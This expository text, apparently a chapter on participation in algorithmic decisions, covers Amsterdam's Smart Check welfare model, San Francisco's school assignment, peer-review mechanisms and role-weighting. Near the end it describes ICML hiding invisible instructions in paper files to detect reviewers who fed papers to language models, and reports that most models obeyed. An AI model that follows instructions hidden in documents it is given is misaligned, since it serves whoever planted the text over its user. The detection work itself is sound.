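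The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding cases that needed investigating. The cut-off was probably too low, because more than half the cases in the training data had needed investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

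The gap may be partly due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. This may be why the city called the bias analysis inconclusive in its evaluation.

Openresearch.amsterdam also describes the pilot's other results more favourably, reporting better performance than the old method and fewer wrong flags. The journalists' account is easier to check because they published their data. But Lighthouse Reports notes that the model replaced the caseworkers' check during the pilot, so nobody knew which of these applicants the caseworkers would have flagged. This makes any comparison with the old method uncertain. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart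 Check as out of use but still lists more equal treatment among its advantages.

### Why the city stopped, and what became of the Council

De Zwart recommended in early November 2023 that the city end the project. Some staff wanted about another year to improve the model. Later that month the alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model would avoid discrimination. He later told the city council that a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost roughly €535,000.

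It is hard to say how much the Participation Council contributed to this outcome. It warned of discrimination 20 months before the alderman gave that as his reason for stopping, and Openresearch.amsterdam credits it with a crucial role in the model's development. But the city carried on after the warning in March 2022 and stopped in November 2023, once it had test results it could not defend. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions mounting political pressure.

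The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites as the reason an evaluation that found the Participation Council was not working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor with six to twelve members, which also can only advise.

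The new rules bar former members of the old Council from its successor to give other people a turn, but the successor therefore loses everyone who learned from dealing with Smart Check. City staff write up the new council's advice according to its members' wishes. This helps members with little time or experience of drafting, but it means that the city words the advice it receives. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam in verband met een wijziging* (2025) later opened membership to people whom the city executive considers to have relevant experience, expertise or ties with recipients.

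### How San Francisco assigned school places

Families in San Francisco had far more influence over individual results than welfare applicants in Amsterdam. From 2011, the school district let them rank any number of its schools, anywhere in the city. The district wanted to reduce racial segregation, give children more equal access to good schools and make the process transparent. It also decided who had priority at popular schools. Elementary schools put siblings of current pupils first, followed by children from areas where schools had the lowest test scores. Children who lived near a school also had some priority, and a lottery broke ties.

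The district used a version of an algorithm called Top Trading Cycles. Each child points to the first school on their list that still has places, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. Following these pointers eventually leads to a loop. Every child in the loop gets a place at the school they are pointing to, and the process repeats with the remaining children and places. Suppose Ava has the highest priority at Hill School but prefers Bay School, while Ben has the highest priority at Bay but prefers Hill. They form a loop, so Ava gets a place at Bay and Ben gets one at Hill. In theory, families can't get a better place by misstating their preferences, whereas voters can sometimes gain by doing so under the Borda rule.

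The order of priority matters when there are too few places. Suppose Hill has one place left, and both children now rank it first. Ava lives nearby and Ben lives in an area with low test scores. If low-scoring areas come first, Hill points to Ben and he gets the place. If nearby families come first, Ava gets it, even though the families' rankings haven't changed.

In 2014, the district considered a similar change, which would have put local children ahead of those from underserved areas. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) reports that the district rejected the proposal after Matt Kasman, a doctoral student at Stanford, presented its decision makers with simulations showing that the change would slow progress towards equal access. Kasman could thus influence the order of priority, which thousands of families had no way to do through their rankings. Robertson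 and Salehi suggest asking families about the order of priority as well as about schools.

### Unequal use of the same choice

Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, examined how the system worked in practice. They interviewed 13 parents, read 128 forum posts by people who had used the system and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

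| | Children with priority for low-scoring areas | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Schools ranked, on average | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Assigned their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Third-graders meeting the English standard at the school they joined, on average | 45% | 57% |

The priority helped, since only 32% of third-graders met the standard at the average school in the children's own neighbourhoods. Nearly all of these children got their first choice, but they still went to lower-scoring schools than other children. Some families couldn't reach a better school. One parent without a car described being offered a school up a steep hill for a kindergartner with special needs. Other families may have wanted a school close to home or one with more children from a similar background.

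Choosing a school also took a lot of work. One parent compared the school tours to a full-time job. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and some received contradictory advice, such as to list as many schools as possible or to list only two. Families who didn't like their result could enter further rounds, and forum users recommended repeated visits to the enrolment office. Families with little free time could do less of this work.

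Robertson and colleagues suggest that longer lists may reflect more strategic behaviour among privileged families, though they also offer other explanations. List length is weak evidence of strategy, because a family with a 58% chance of getting its first choice can honestly list more schools as insurance, while a family almost certain to get its first choice has little reason to research eleven schools. The interviews and forum posts are better evidence that parents tried to game the system.

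However, the interviews mostly reflect better-off families. Of the 12 parents who described their backgrounds, one had a low income, none was Black, and all lived in households where someone had a degree. Robertson and colleagues recruited them through parenting groups on email and Facebook, and acknowledge that their data don't adequately represent low-income, Black and Hispanic families. A school district that invited comments through the same groups would probably underrepresent these families too.

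In December 2018 the Board of Education voted to replace the system after finding that segregation had increased since 2011 and that many parents were dissatisfied. The Board later approved a plan for families to choose among schools in a zone around their home. The district postponed introducing the plan, and it is unclear whether it is now in use.

### Input to a rule and power over it

Families in San Francisco supplied information that the rule used, while the Council in Amsterdam commented on the rule itself. Neither could decide what the rule would be.

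| Decision | Amsterdam | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use an algorithm | City executive, against the Council's advice | School district |
| What the algorithm should achieve | City officials | School district |
| Which facts or priorities to use | City officials, after advice from the Council | School district |
| The result for one person | City staff, with help from the model | Algorithm, using families' rankings and the district's priorities |

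More input doesn't necessarily give people more power. A family that ranks 20 schools gives the district more information than a family that ranks two, but it has no more say over the priorities. The schools would have remained segregated even if every child had received their first choice, because families' preferences were also segregated.

Some views can't be expressed in the input an algorithm accepts. The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted the district to create good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods and protect local children's access to them. No ranking of existing schools could convey that. If a family reluctantly ranked a distant school first because the nearby one was weak, the algorithm would treat the distant school as the one the family wanted most.

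Amsterdam's critics also had ideas that the consultation didn't cover. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the burden of paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Officials had decided to work on incorrect applications before they asked for advice, so the Council could comment on that project but had little chance of replacing it.

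Unlike advice, a vote counts even if it persuades no one. In Pittsburgh, the recipient organisations' 24 votes out of 100 could change which pantry came first even if the staff disagreed. Advisers have to convince whoever makes the decision. They can sometimes have more influence than a quarter of the votes would give them, but even expert advisers can fail completely, as when the transplant network's Board overrode its own lung committee.

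### Consultation as a source of legitimacy

Critics of consultation argue that it can make a decision look democratic without giving participants any influence over it. Robertson and Salehi conclude that relying on individual preferences in San Francisco created "only a facade of democracy" and made it harder for people to challenge the system. A parent disappointed with the result had already submitted a ranking, and the algorithm had used it.

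Amsterdam's rules give this criticism some support. The Gemeente Amsterdam ordinance of 2015 gave the Participation Council two purposes, to monitor the quality of the city's services and to increase support for the way the city carried out the law. The second purpose makes it awkward for the council to advise the city to stop a project, even when that is the right advice. In July 2024, after the project had ended, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) presented it under the heading of "working with a citizen panel for innovation", although the panel had opposed the project.

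But the Council didn't lend Smart Check much legitimacy, because it put its objection in writing and then withdrew. The city could say it had consulted recipients, but not that they agreed. Robertson and colleagues argue that designers should accept refusal as a legitimate way to engage with technology. Refusal works best when the public can read the reasons for it and organisers don't count the people who walked out as evidence that participation succeeded.

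One defence of leaving such bodies without a vote is that elected representatives answer to everyone. The Participation Council, whose members were unelected, spoke for about 35,000 welfare recipients, but other residents also pay for benefits and want the city to spend the money properly. In San Francisco, an elected board could consider children whose parents never joined a forum or filled in a survey.

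This is a good reason for an elected body to have the final word, but it does not justify what happened in Amsterdam. For most of the project, officials and an alderman overrode the recipients' advice, and elected members had no chance to weigh it. The city council learned of Smart Check in March 2023, shortly before the pilot and a year after the Participation Council had advised against it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member of the city council, told the reporters that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

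Another defence is that advice can improve a design even when the decision maker rejects its main conclusion. Smart Check used fewer facts and ignored age because of the Council. For *Participatory AI in marginalized communities*, el Moussaoui (2023) held discussions in community centres in Dutch neighbourhoods and found that residents offered useful perspectives that designers would otherwise miss. But the value of such changes still needs testing. Removing age from a model doesn't guarantee fair treatment of old and young applicants, because other facts can stand in for it. A city can also more easily claim to have listened to its advisers if it makes the small changes they ask for.

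### A veto instead of a weight

A veto would let decision subjects block a rule without choosing its replacement. In the earlier example of an office choosing whether to reject doubtful applications (A), send them to a second reader (B) or accept them (C), the staff got A when they had 60% of the weight. If the applicants could veto one policy, they would veto A, and B would then win because the staff and former applicants both prefer it to C.

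Suppose each group could veto its last choice. The applicants would remove A, and both other groups would remove C. Only B would remain, so it would win under head-count, equal group or role weighting, and the groups wouldn't need to agree on the weights. But if the former applicants had ranked B last, the vetoes would have removed all three policies, and the office would have kept its existing rule.

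The existing rule therefore matters. In Amsterdam it was screening by caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. A veto in March 2022 would have saved money and spared nearly 1,600 applicants the pilot. But it might also have kept the caseworkers' bias hidden, since the city measured it while developing the model. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to the caseworkers. It has promised a report on their biases but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

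A veto would be harder to arrange in San Francisco because families wanted different things. Parents near popular schools pressed for a return to neighbourhood schools. About three-quarters of the children who had priority because they lived in low-scoring areas went to schools outside those areas, and a strict neighbourhood system would have taken that option away. If a parents' council resembled the people who agreed to interviews, better-off families could use its veto to block a rule that helped poorer ones.

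A power to delay might have suited Amsterdam better than an absolute veto. Under such a power, if the Participation Council objected to a project, the city executive could proceed only after the elected city council had debated the objection and voted. The city council would then have debated Smart Check in the spring of 2022, before the city spent another year on it. It could still have approved the pilot, but it would have had to do so in public and respond to the Participation Council's reasons.

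A body with the power to delay officials would need to be independent of them. Under Amsterdam's January 2025 ordinance, the city executive appoints the members of the new advisory council and can dismiss them for poor performance or "other weighty reasons". Members might hesitate to use even a temporary veto against officials who could remove them.

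## Conference peer review: when the judged are also the judges

At a computer science conference, many of the people being judged are also judges, unlike in Amsterdam, where officials did not have to undergo the checks they designed for welfare applicants. Researchers submit papers, other researchers review them, and organisers called program chairs use the reviews to decide which papers to accept. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in AI, required researchers to nominate a qualified reviewer for every paper they submitted, and anyone who submitted four or more papers had to review or help organise, with some exceptions.

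When authors and reviewers are largely the same people, weighting one group's views against the other's is of little use. Organisers instead have to deal with reviewers who apply different standards and who may each benefit when a rival's paper fails.

### One standard from many reviewers

At the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10 on originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality, then gave an overall recommendation from 1 to 10. Two reviewers could agree on all five scores and still disagree about the recommendation, because one cared more about originality. Whether a paper was accepted therefore depended partly on who reviewed it. Suppose 60% of reviewers would accept an original but rough paper and 40% would reject it. If three reviewers are assigned at random, there is a 35% chance that most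 of them will want to reject it.

*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) describes a rule that the organisers of the 2013 AAAI conference told reviewers to use for turning scores on eight criteria into a recommendation. The organisers wanted exciting but imperfect papers, so a "strong accept" required a 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and no 1 on any. A paper that scored 5 for clarity and 2 on everything else would have qualified. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

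Noothigattu and colleagues proposed learning the standard from the reviews. Each review is an example of how one person turned several scores into a recommendation. A program looks for a single function *f* that does this for everybody, with the restriction that a paper scoring at least as well as another on every criterion can't get a lower recommendation. Among these functions, it picks the one whose results differ least from the reviewers' recommendations. It then applies *f* to the scores in each review and replaces the reviewer's own recommendation with the result.

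There are many ways to add up disagreement. The researchers considered a family of them:

$$\left\{\sum_{i}\left[\sum_{a}\left|y_{ia}-f(x_{ia})\right|^{p}\right]^{q/p}\right\}^{1/q}$$

Here *x* is the list of scores that reviewer *i* gave paper *a*, and *y* is the recommendation. The inner sum measures how badly *f* fits one reviewer, and the outer sum combines these errors across reviewers. A higher *p* gives a reviewer's large disagreements with *f* more weight relative to small ones. A higher *q* gives more weight to the reviewers whom *f* fits worst. When *q* is infinite, only the worst-fitted reviewer matters, as under maximin.

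To choose *p* and *q*, Noothigattu and colleagues imagined a simple case in which every reviewer reads every paper and all agree on its criterion scores. They set three conditions:

- *Consensus*: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, *f* gives it too.
- *Efficiency*: if one paper's recommendations, sorted from high to low, are each at least as high as another's, *f* can't give it a lower result.
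- *Strategyproofness*: no reviewer can bring the results closer to their own opinions by misreporting them.

They proved that only *p* = *q* = 1 meets all three. The table shows how other choices fail.

| Choice | Honest recommendations | Result | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* above 1 | One paper: 1, 0 | 0.5, but 1 if the first reviewer claims 2 | Strategyproofness |
| *p* = 2, *q* = 1 | First paper: 2, 0, 0; second paper: 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 for the first, 0.30 for the second | Efficiency |
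| *p* infinite, *q* = 1 | First paper: 0, 2; second paper: 1, 1 | 0.5 for both | Consensus |

In the simple case, *f* with *p* = *q* = 1 gives each paper the median of its recommendations. A reviewer whose recommendation is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating.

This choice also affects whose views count. The program adds up disagreement across all reviews, so someone who wrote eight has eight times the weight of someone who wrote one. In the IJCAI data, the 48% of reviewers who wrote seven or more supplied 65% of the reviews. The median also favours majorities. In the example, the 60% would determine the recommendation for every original but rough paper, and the other 40% would have no effect. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a conference could learn separate standards for theorists and applied researchers, but they leave open how to compute them efficiently.

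### The standard in the IJCAI reviews

The data covered 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers, of which IJCAI had accepted 649. When the program selected the same number of papers using the learned standard, 79.2% of its choices matched IJCAI's, so about 135 accepted papers would have lost their places to others. Technical quality and significance had a strong and roughly linear effect on the learned recommendation. Writing and relevance mattered only when they were very bad or excellent.

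Noothigattu and colleagues believe their selection is better because it represents the community's opinion. Nobody knows which papers deserved to get in, so the data can't confirm this. The real decisions may also have reflected discussions or judgements that the formula leaves out. Comparing their selection with the plain median of the original recommendations would have shown how many of the 135 changes came from the shared standard.

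On average, reviewers' recommendations differed from the learned ones by only 0.47 points, but this probably understates how much reviewers disagreed. Five scores can be combined in 100,000 ways, so many combinations probably appear in only one or a few reviews. When a combination appears in only one review, *f* can copy that reviewer's recommendation unless doing so breaks the restriction on higher scores, so the "community" standard for an unusual paper may be one person's opinion. *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022), a later analysis of the method, describes the main effect of applying *f* as changing recommendations to make them consistent with that restriction across reviewers.

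On real papers, raising *q* from 1 to 3 with *p* held at 1 changed about 17% of the selection, while raising *p* from 1 to 3 with *q* held at 1 changed about 8%. Choosing *q* means deciding how much to favour the reviewers who fit the standard worst, which is a question about influence, much like the choice of group weights. The three conditions settle that question only for people who accept all of them.

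### The incentive to mark down a rival

The strategyproofness condition protects against reviewers who want the standard to match their own taste, but not against reviewers who want their own papers accepted. Such a reviewer can give a rival's paper low scores on the criteria, and *f* will turn them into a low recommendation.

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, tested whether people do this. In a laboratory, 144 participants drew images on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. Each round, every participant scored three other people's images from 0 to 10. Artists and reviewers were anonymous to each other. High-scoring images were displayed and earned their creators money. In one version every displayed image earned a fixed sum, and in the competitive version the successful artists shared the reward.

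According to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an account by one of the researchers, a number of reviewers in the competitive version deliberately gave low scores to people who had chosen the same exhibition. Reviewers also agreed with each other less. Competition made the images more varied and innovative over time, but it did not significantly raise their creativity as rated by 620 outsiders in 23,627 evaluations. Reviewers rejected more images under competition, including more good ones, so the average quality of those on display did not improve.

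This is good evidence that people will mark down rivals when they face only a few of them and the reward is immediate. Reviewers at a large conference have less reason to do so. If a conference accepts 2,500 of 10,000 papers, getting one rival paper rejected opens a place for one of the 7,500 that would otherwise have been rejected, and that paper will rarely be the reviewer's own. The incentive is stronger when two groups are racing to publish the same idea, or when an organiser compares a small batch of papers on one topic.

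Even a small number of selfish reviewers can drastically lower scientific standards, according to work by Thurner and Hanel cited in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018). One response is to look for cheating afterwards. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) presents a statistical test for settings where people rank some of their peers, and checks it on data from an experiment that gave participants a reason to cheat. The test limits false alarms, but organisers still have to decide what to do with the people it flags.

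### Splitting the participants

A selection method can also remove the incentive to lie. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies groups that choose winners from among their own members, where each member cares only about being chosen. Its method assigns members at random to two subgroups and selects half the winners from each, using only recommendations from the other. Members can't affect who wins in their own subgroup, so lying can't help them.

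Suppose six researchers have each submitted a paper and a conference will accept two. The random split puts Asha, Bruno and Chen in group 1 and Dina, Emil and Farah in group 2.

| Researcher | Group | Recommends | Recommendations received | From the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1 | Bruno | 1 | 1 |
| Bruno | 1 | Emil | 2 | 0 |
| Chen | 1 | Bruno, Emil | 0 | 0 |
| Dina | 2 | Asha | 0 | 0 |
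| Emil | 2 | Farah | 3 | 2 |
| Farah | 2 | Emil | 1 | 0 |

A simple count selects Emil and Bruno, who have five recommendations between them. But Asha could gain by not recommending Bruno. Bruno would then have one recommendation, the same as Asha and Farah, and Asha would get the place if ties were broken alphabetically.

Under the split, Asha's opinion of Bruno doesn't count, so she has no reason to hide it. The method selects Asha from group 1 and Emil from group 2, who have four recommendations between them. Bruno isn't selected because both his supporters are in his own group. Six people can be split into two groups of three in ten ways. The method selects Bruno and Emil in four of these splits, and over all ten the selected pair averages 4.1 recommendations instead of 5.

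The loss can be much worse. Suppose there is one place and only one recommendation. The recommended person wins only if the method draws the winner from their group and their supporter is in the other group. Each has a chance of about one half, so the recommended person wins about a quarter of the time. Alon and colleagues proved that, with two random groups, the winners' expected total number of recommendations is always at least a quarter of the best possible. With more places and more groups, the loss shrinks towards zero.

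The method needs randomness. Suppose two people recommend each other and a fixed rule gives the only place to the first. If the second person stops recommending the first, the second becomes the only person with a recommendation. A strategyproof rule must still leave them out, because changing their answer can't be allowed to help them. Alon and colleagues proved that when there are fewer places than people, a fixed rule that fills every place can't both be strategyproof and guarantee that at least one recommended person gets a place whenever anyone is recommended.

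Splitting also fails to prevent collusion, because two friends in different groups can agree to praise each other and mark down each other's rivals. A rule that also prevented such deals could hardly do better in the worst case than picking winners at random, so conferences have to deal with collusion in other ways. ICML forbids it, including unspoken arrangements, and can reject the papers of people who take part.

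### Splitting a real conference

Conference papers usually have several authors, many of whom have several papers. Authors connected through a chain of shared papers must go into the same group, or a reviewer could influence a paper they had helped write. If the chains joined everybody, no split would be possible.

Xu and colleagues checked this on the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which received 489 papers from 1,417 authors. The authors fell into 253 separate clusters, the largest with 371 people and 133 papers. The conference could therefore be split, but those 133 papers would have needed reviewers from outside the cluster, who might know less about them. Removing the 50 authors with the most papers (only 3.5% of all authors) from the reviewer pool cut the largest cluster to 18 papers.

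Their method ranks the papers in each group separately and then merges the two rankings at regular intervals. This assumes that the groups contain equally good papers, which is reasonable when the groups are large and quality doesn't depend on who has written with whom. But the merging can produce odd results for individual papers. Xu and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about authorship, no strategyproof method can always respect the unanimous judgement of the reviewers who compared two papers.

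The other cost is expertise. A researcher's closest rival may be the person best able to judge the work, and a split can rule that person out by putting both in the same group. In *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) measured this loss with similarity scores, which estimate how well each reviewer's knowledge matches each paper. They give a simple example in which some loss is unavoidable. Suppose only Bruno can judge Asha's paper, only Chen can judge Bruno's and only Asha can judge Chen's. Any division into two groups puts at least two of them together, so at least one paper loses its expert. When each paper needs three reviewers, even the best split loses 43% of the total similarity in the worst case.

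Real losses were smaller. The table shows the results for the 2018 ICLR conference, with three reviews for each paper.

| Method | Loss of reviewer match |
|---|---|
| Random split | 16.8% |
| Split chosen to protect the match | 11.7% |
| The same, without reviewers who had more than three papers | 8.9% |

The result in the last row required removing only 53 reviewers, which also made the groups almost equal in size. Xu and colleagues reported a similar loss of 11% with a simpler split. A loss of this size seems acceptable if reviewers often mark down rivals, but not if they rarely do, because it would affect every paper. Evidence of how often this happens at conferences would therefore be more useful than a slightly better algorithm.

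Dhull and colleagues also found a way to avoid the loss when each person has exactly one paper. With three reviews for each paper, seven groups are enough to keep every reviewer in the ideal assignment. But the organisers must choose winners separately in each group, so a good paper might miss out because its group happened to be strong.

These tests also date from when conferences were much smaller. ICML received very roughly 25,000 submissions in 2026, and authors with many papers may now link most of the field. A split could require removing far more of the busiest researchers, who are often among the most experienced reviewers.

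### Asking the same people twice about AI

Conferences have recently had to decide whether reviewers may use language models, and their members disagree about this both as authors and as reviewers. Language models can save reviewers time, but authors may not want anyone to give their unpublished work to a model or let a model judge it.

For its 2026 conference, ICLR made one set of rules on language model use for everybody, based as far as possible on its existing code of ethics. Anyone who used a language model had to disclose it, and authors and reviewers remained responsible for what they submitted. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that careless use, such as inventing references in a review, could lead ICLR to reject the reviewer's own papers.

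Before setting its 2026 policy on language models in reviews, ICML ran two anonymous surveys of people who had reviewed for the previous year's conference, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) describe in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. The first went to 1,100 reviewers in November 2025, and 150 replied. It offered a strict policy and a looser one, both of which allowed some use of language models. Several respondents asked why a ban was not an option. The chairs then sent a second survey, with a complete ban as the strict option, to 500 other reviewers, and 74 replied.

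The second survey asked people which policy they would want in each role. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred permission. As authors, about half would require a ban for their own papers and half would allow language models. With 74 answers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a majority vote on a single rule could have gone either way. The chairs surveyed only past reviewers, so first-time authors, who might have worried more about how others would treat their work, had no say.

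The chairs decided to have two policies:

- Policy A banned language models in reviewing.
- Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish their writing. It did not allow reviewers to ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses or have it write the review.

Authors could require Policy A for a paper or allow Policy B. Reviewers also stated a preference, and each received one policy for all their assigned papers. Under ICML's published rules, a reviewer who preferred A would always get it, while one who preferred B might have to follow A if too few people had volunteered. Authors who allowed B could still get some reviewers who followed A. Neither side could see what the other had chosen.

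Authors could, in effect, bar reviewers from using language models on their papers, and reviewers could refuse to use them. ICML could offer these choices because most of the dispute concerned individual papers and the people reviewing them. Amsterdam could not so easily have let each welfare applicant choose a fraud check, since applicants with something to hide would have picked the weakest one.

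Being both authors and reviewers helped limit what people could demand of others. Any reviewer whose own paper required Policy A also had to be willing to review under it. Survey respondents overwhelmingly considered this rule fair, and the rule also increased the number of reviewers available for those papers.

Papers reviewed under different policies still competed for the same places. If reviewers who used language models gave higher scores, authors who had refused to allow their use would be at a disadvantage. ICML reserved the right to assign some reviewers' policies at random, within the permitted choices, so it could compare scores and correct for any systematic difference.

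### When reviewers broke the rule

In March 2026, ICML announced that it had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their nominated reviewers had broken Policy A. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) explains how the chairs caught these reviewers. For each paper, a program picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction to the file, invisible to human readers, telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a model and copied its answer would probably submit a review containing both.

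The chairs found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Each of these reviewers had chosen Policy A or said that either policy was acceptable, and nobody who strongly preferred B had to follow A. A person checked every flagged review. The chairs deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used language models in more than half of their reviews.

The true number of violations was probably higher. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could avoid detection by rewriting the text or removing the instruction, and people knew about the method for almost the whole review period. The figures also exclude violations of Policy B, because the chairs acted only on Policy A reviews, so a reviewer who wanted a model to do all the work would have been safer choosing B.

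Agarwal and colleagues did not judge the quality of the reviews they deleted. The reviewers had broken a promise, which is reasonable grounds for punishing them. But the penalty also fell on co-authors who may have known nothing about the broken promise, and whose papers were not decided on their merits. Deleting the reviews hurt other authors too, because some papers then needed new reviewers late in the process. A conference that does not pay its reviewers has few other penalties available, and threatening the reviewers' own papers is effective because they are also authors.

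## People who change roles: whose view counts, and when

A student who dislikes an admissions rule may be a professor ten years later and apply the same rule to others. Zhang and colleagues found that students and faculty wanted to avoid different errors, and asked how to combine the two groups' views when people can move between groups. They did not answer the question. Someone has to decide which group a person's vote should be counted in after they move. The person's views may have changed with the move, or may have differed from other applicants' views all along. Answers they gave before moving may also be out of date.

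### Where to count the former applicants

In the earlier example of doubtful applications, three staff ranked the policies in the order A (reject), B (second reader), C (accept). Twelve applicants ranked them C, B, A, and three former applicants who now review applications ranked them B, A, C. Suppose the office recognises only two groups and gives decision makers 55% of the weight and decision subjects 45%. It averages the Borda points within each group, as before.

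| How the office counts the three former applicants | A | B | C | Winner | Weight of each former applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As decision makers, their current role | 0.825 | 1.275 | 0.9 | B | 9.2% |
| As decision subjects, their former role | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.72 | A | 3.0% |
| Half a vote in each group | 0.97 | 1.23 | 0.80 | B | 7.8% |
| As a third group with 10% of the weight | 1.09 | 1.10 | 0.81 | B | 3.3% |
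| Not at all (recusal) | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | A | 0% |

Counting the former applicants as decision subjects adds three people to the applicants' side but produces the policy that applicants like least, because the three staff then control the whole 55%. When the former applicants count as decision makers, they share that 55% and pull it towards B. An office that wanted to reject doubtful applications could therefore classify its former applicants as decision subjects and present this as generous.

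Using people's current role is simple and easy to check, but it treats someone who joined the committee last month like someone who joined twenty years ago. Splitting a former applicant's vote equally between the two groups favors their view as a decision maker, because that group is smaller and half a vote counts for more in it. Putting former applicants in a separate group makes their views visible, and B wins once that group has more than about 9% of the weight. But the office must then choose another weight, and reviewers who become applicants again might want a group of their own.

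Recusal suits individual cases, such as when a reviewer's own application is under discussion. It is a poor way to choose a general rule because it excludes the only people who have seen both sides. For general rules, classifying people by their current role seems the best default, provided the office also publishes the result under the other classifications.

Letting people choose their own group creates a different problem, because someone who belongs to two groups can pick the one that gives them more influence. In the equal-group version of the kidney results that Larkin reported, someone who was both a hospital professional and a transplant recipient would have had about 6.5 times as much influence by signing up as a patient rather than as a professional.

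### Weighing roles by the time people expect to spend in them

Instead of sorting people into groups, an office could ask everyone to choose a rule without regard to their present role. Harsanyi proposed a thought experiment of this kind. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's circumstances and tastes. If the observer follows expected utility theory, they rank policies by the average payoff:

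$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People behind a *veil of ignorance* choose principles for society's basic institutions without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Rawls argued that they would have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy. Because the choice would bind them for life and some positions could be intolerable, they would protect themselves against the worst outcome. Among other things, they would allow only inequalities of income and wealth that benefited the worst off.

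The two approaches can recommend different policies. If the Borda points in the example were payoffs, Harsanyi's observer would choose C, which averages 1.33 points across the eighteen people, compared with 1.17 for B. Someone who wanted to avoid the worst result would choose B, because it gives everyone at least one point, while A and C each leave some people with none. Rawls did not intend his principles for office rules, and Harsanyi thought focusing on the worst result was unreasonable anyway, since it would lead a person to refuse a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

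Both thought experiments ask people to ignore a role they hold. People who may change roles can also have a selfish reason to consider the other side. For example, an applicant who may later become a reviewer would have to live with a rule that made reviewing unbearable. The strength of this reason depends on how long people expect to spend in each role.

Suppose that each year an applicant has a 5% chance of becoming a reviewer, and a reviewer has a 20% chance of becoming an applicant again. Everyone cares about each year 90% as much as the year before it. The years then have weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10, so the present year makes up a tenth of the total. Let *w* be the share of this discounted future that a person expects to spend as a reviewer, starting as an applicant (*A*) or a reviewer (*R*):

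$$w_A = 0.9\,(0.95\,w_A + 0.05\,w_R)$$

$$w_R = 0.1 + 0.9\,(0.20\,w_A + 0.80\,w_R)$$

Under this solution, a purely self-interested applicant would give reviewers' interests 14% of the weight, and a self-interested reviewer would give them 45%. If nobody ever changed roles, the figures would be 0% and 100%.

Rotation narrows the dispute but doesn't end it. In the admissions example, the hypothetical cut-offs were a 33% chance of success for students and 75% for faculty. If people averaged those cut-offs using the new weights, applicants would want 39% and reviewers 52%. Both would admit someone with a 60% chance, but only applicants would admit someone with a 40% chance.

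Applicants and reviewers would disagree less if they were more patient. In the long run, everyone in this example spends 20% of their time as a reviewer, whatever role they start in. If people cared about next year 99% as much as this one, applicants would give reviewers' interests 19% of the weight, and reviewers would give those interests 23%. About 20% of people would be reviewers at any time, so a perfectly patient person would weigh the two roles as Harsanyi's observer does.

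The result is less balanced when people move in only one direction. If reviewers never became applicants again, applicants would give reviewers' interests 31% of the weight, but reviewers would give applicants' interests none. Graduate admissions is closer to this case, since professors rarely apply for another master's degree. Conference reviewing is closer to rotation because many people hold both roles at once.

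### The applicants who never become reviewers

The calculation gives every applicant the same chance of becoming a reviewer, but rejected applicants rarely join an admissions committee. Suppose one applicant in five has a 25% chance each year and the others have none. The average chance is still 5%, but four-fifths of the applicants have no selfish reason to consider reviewers. The remaining fifth give reviewers' interests about 45% of the weight, so the average across all applicants is 9%, compared with 14% when everyone has the same chance.

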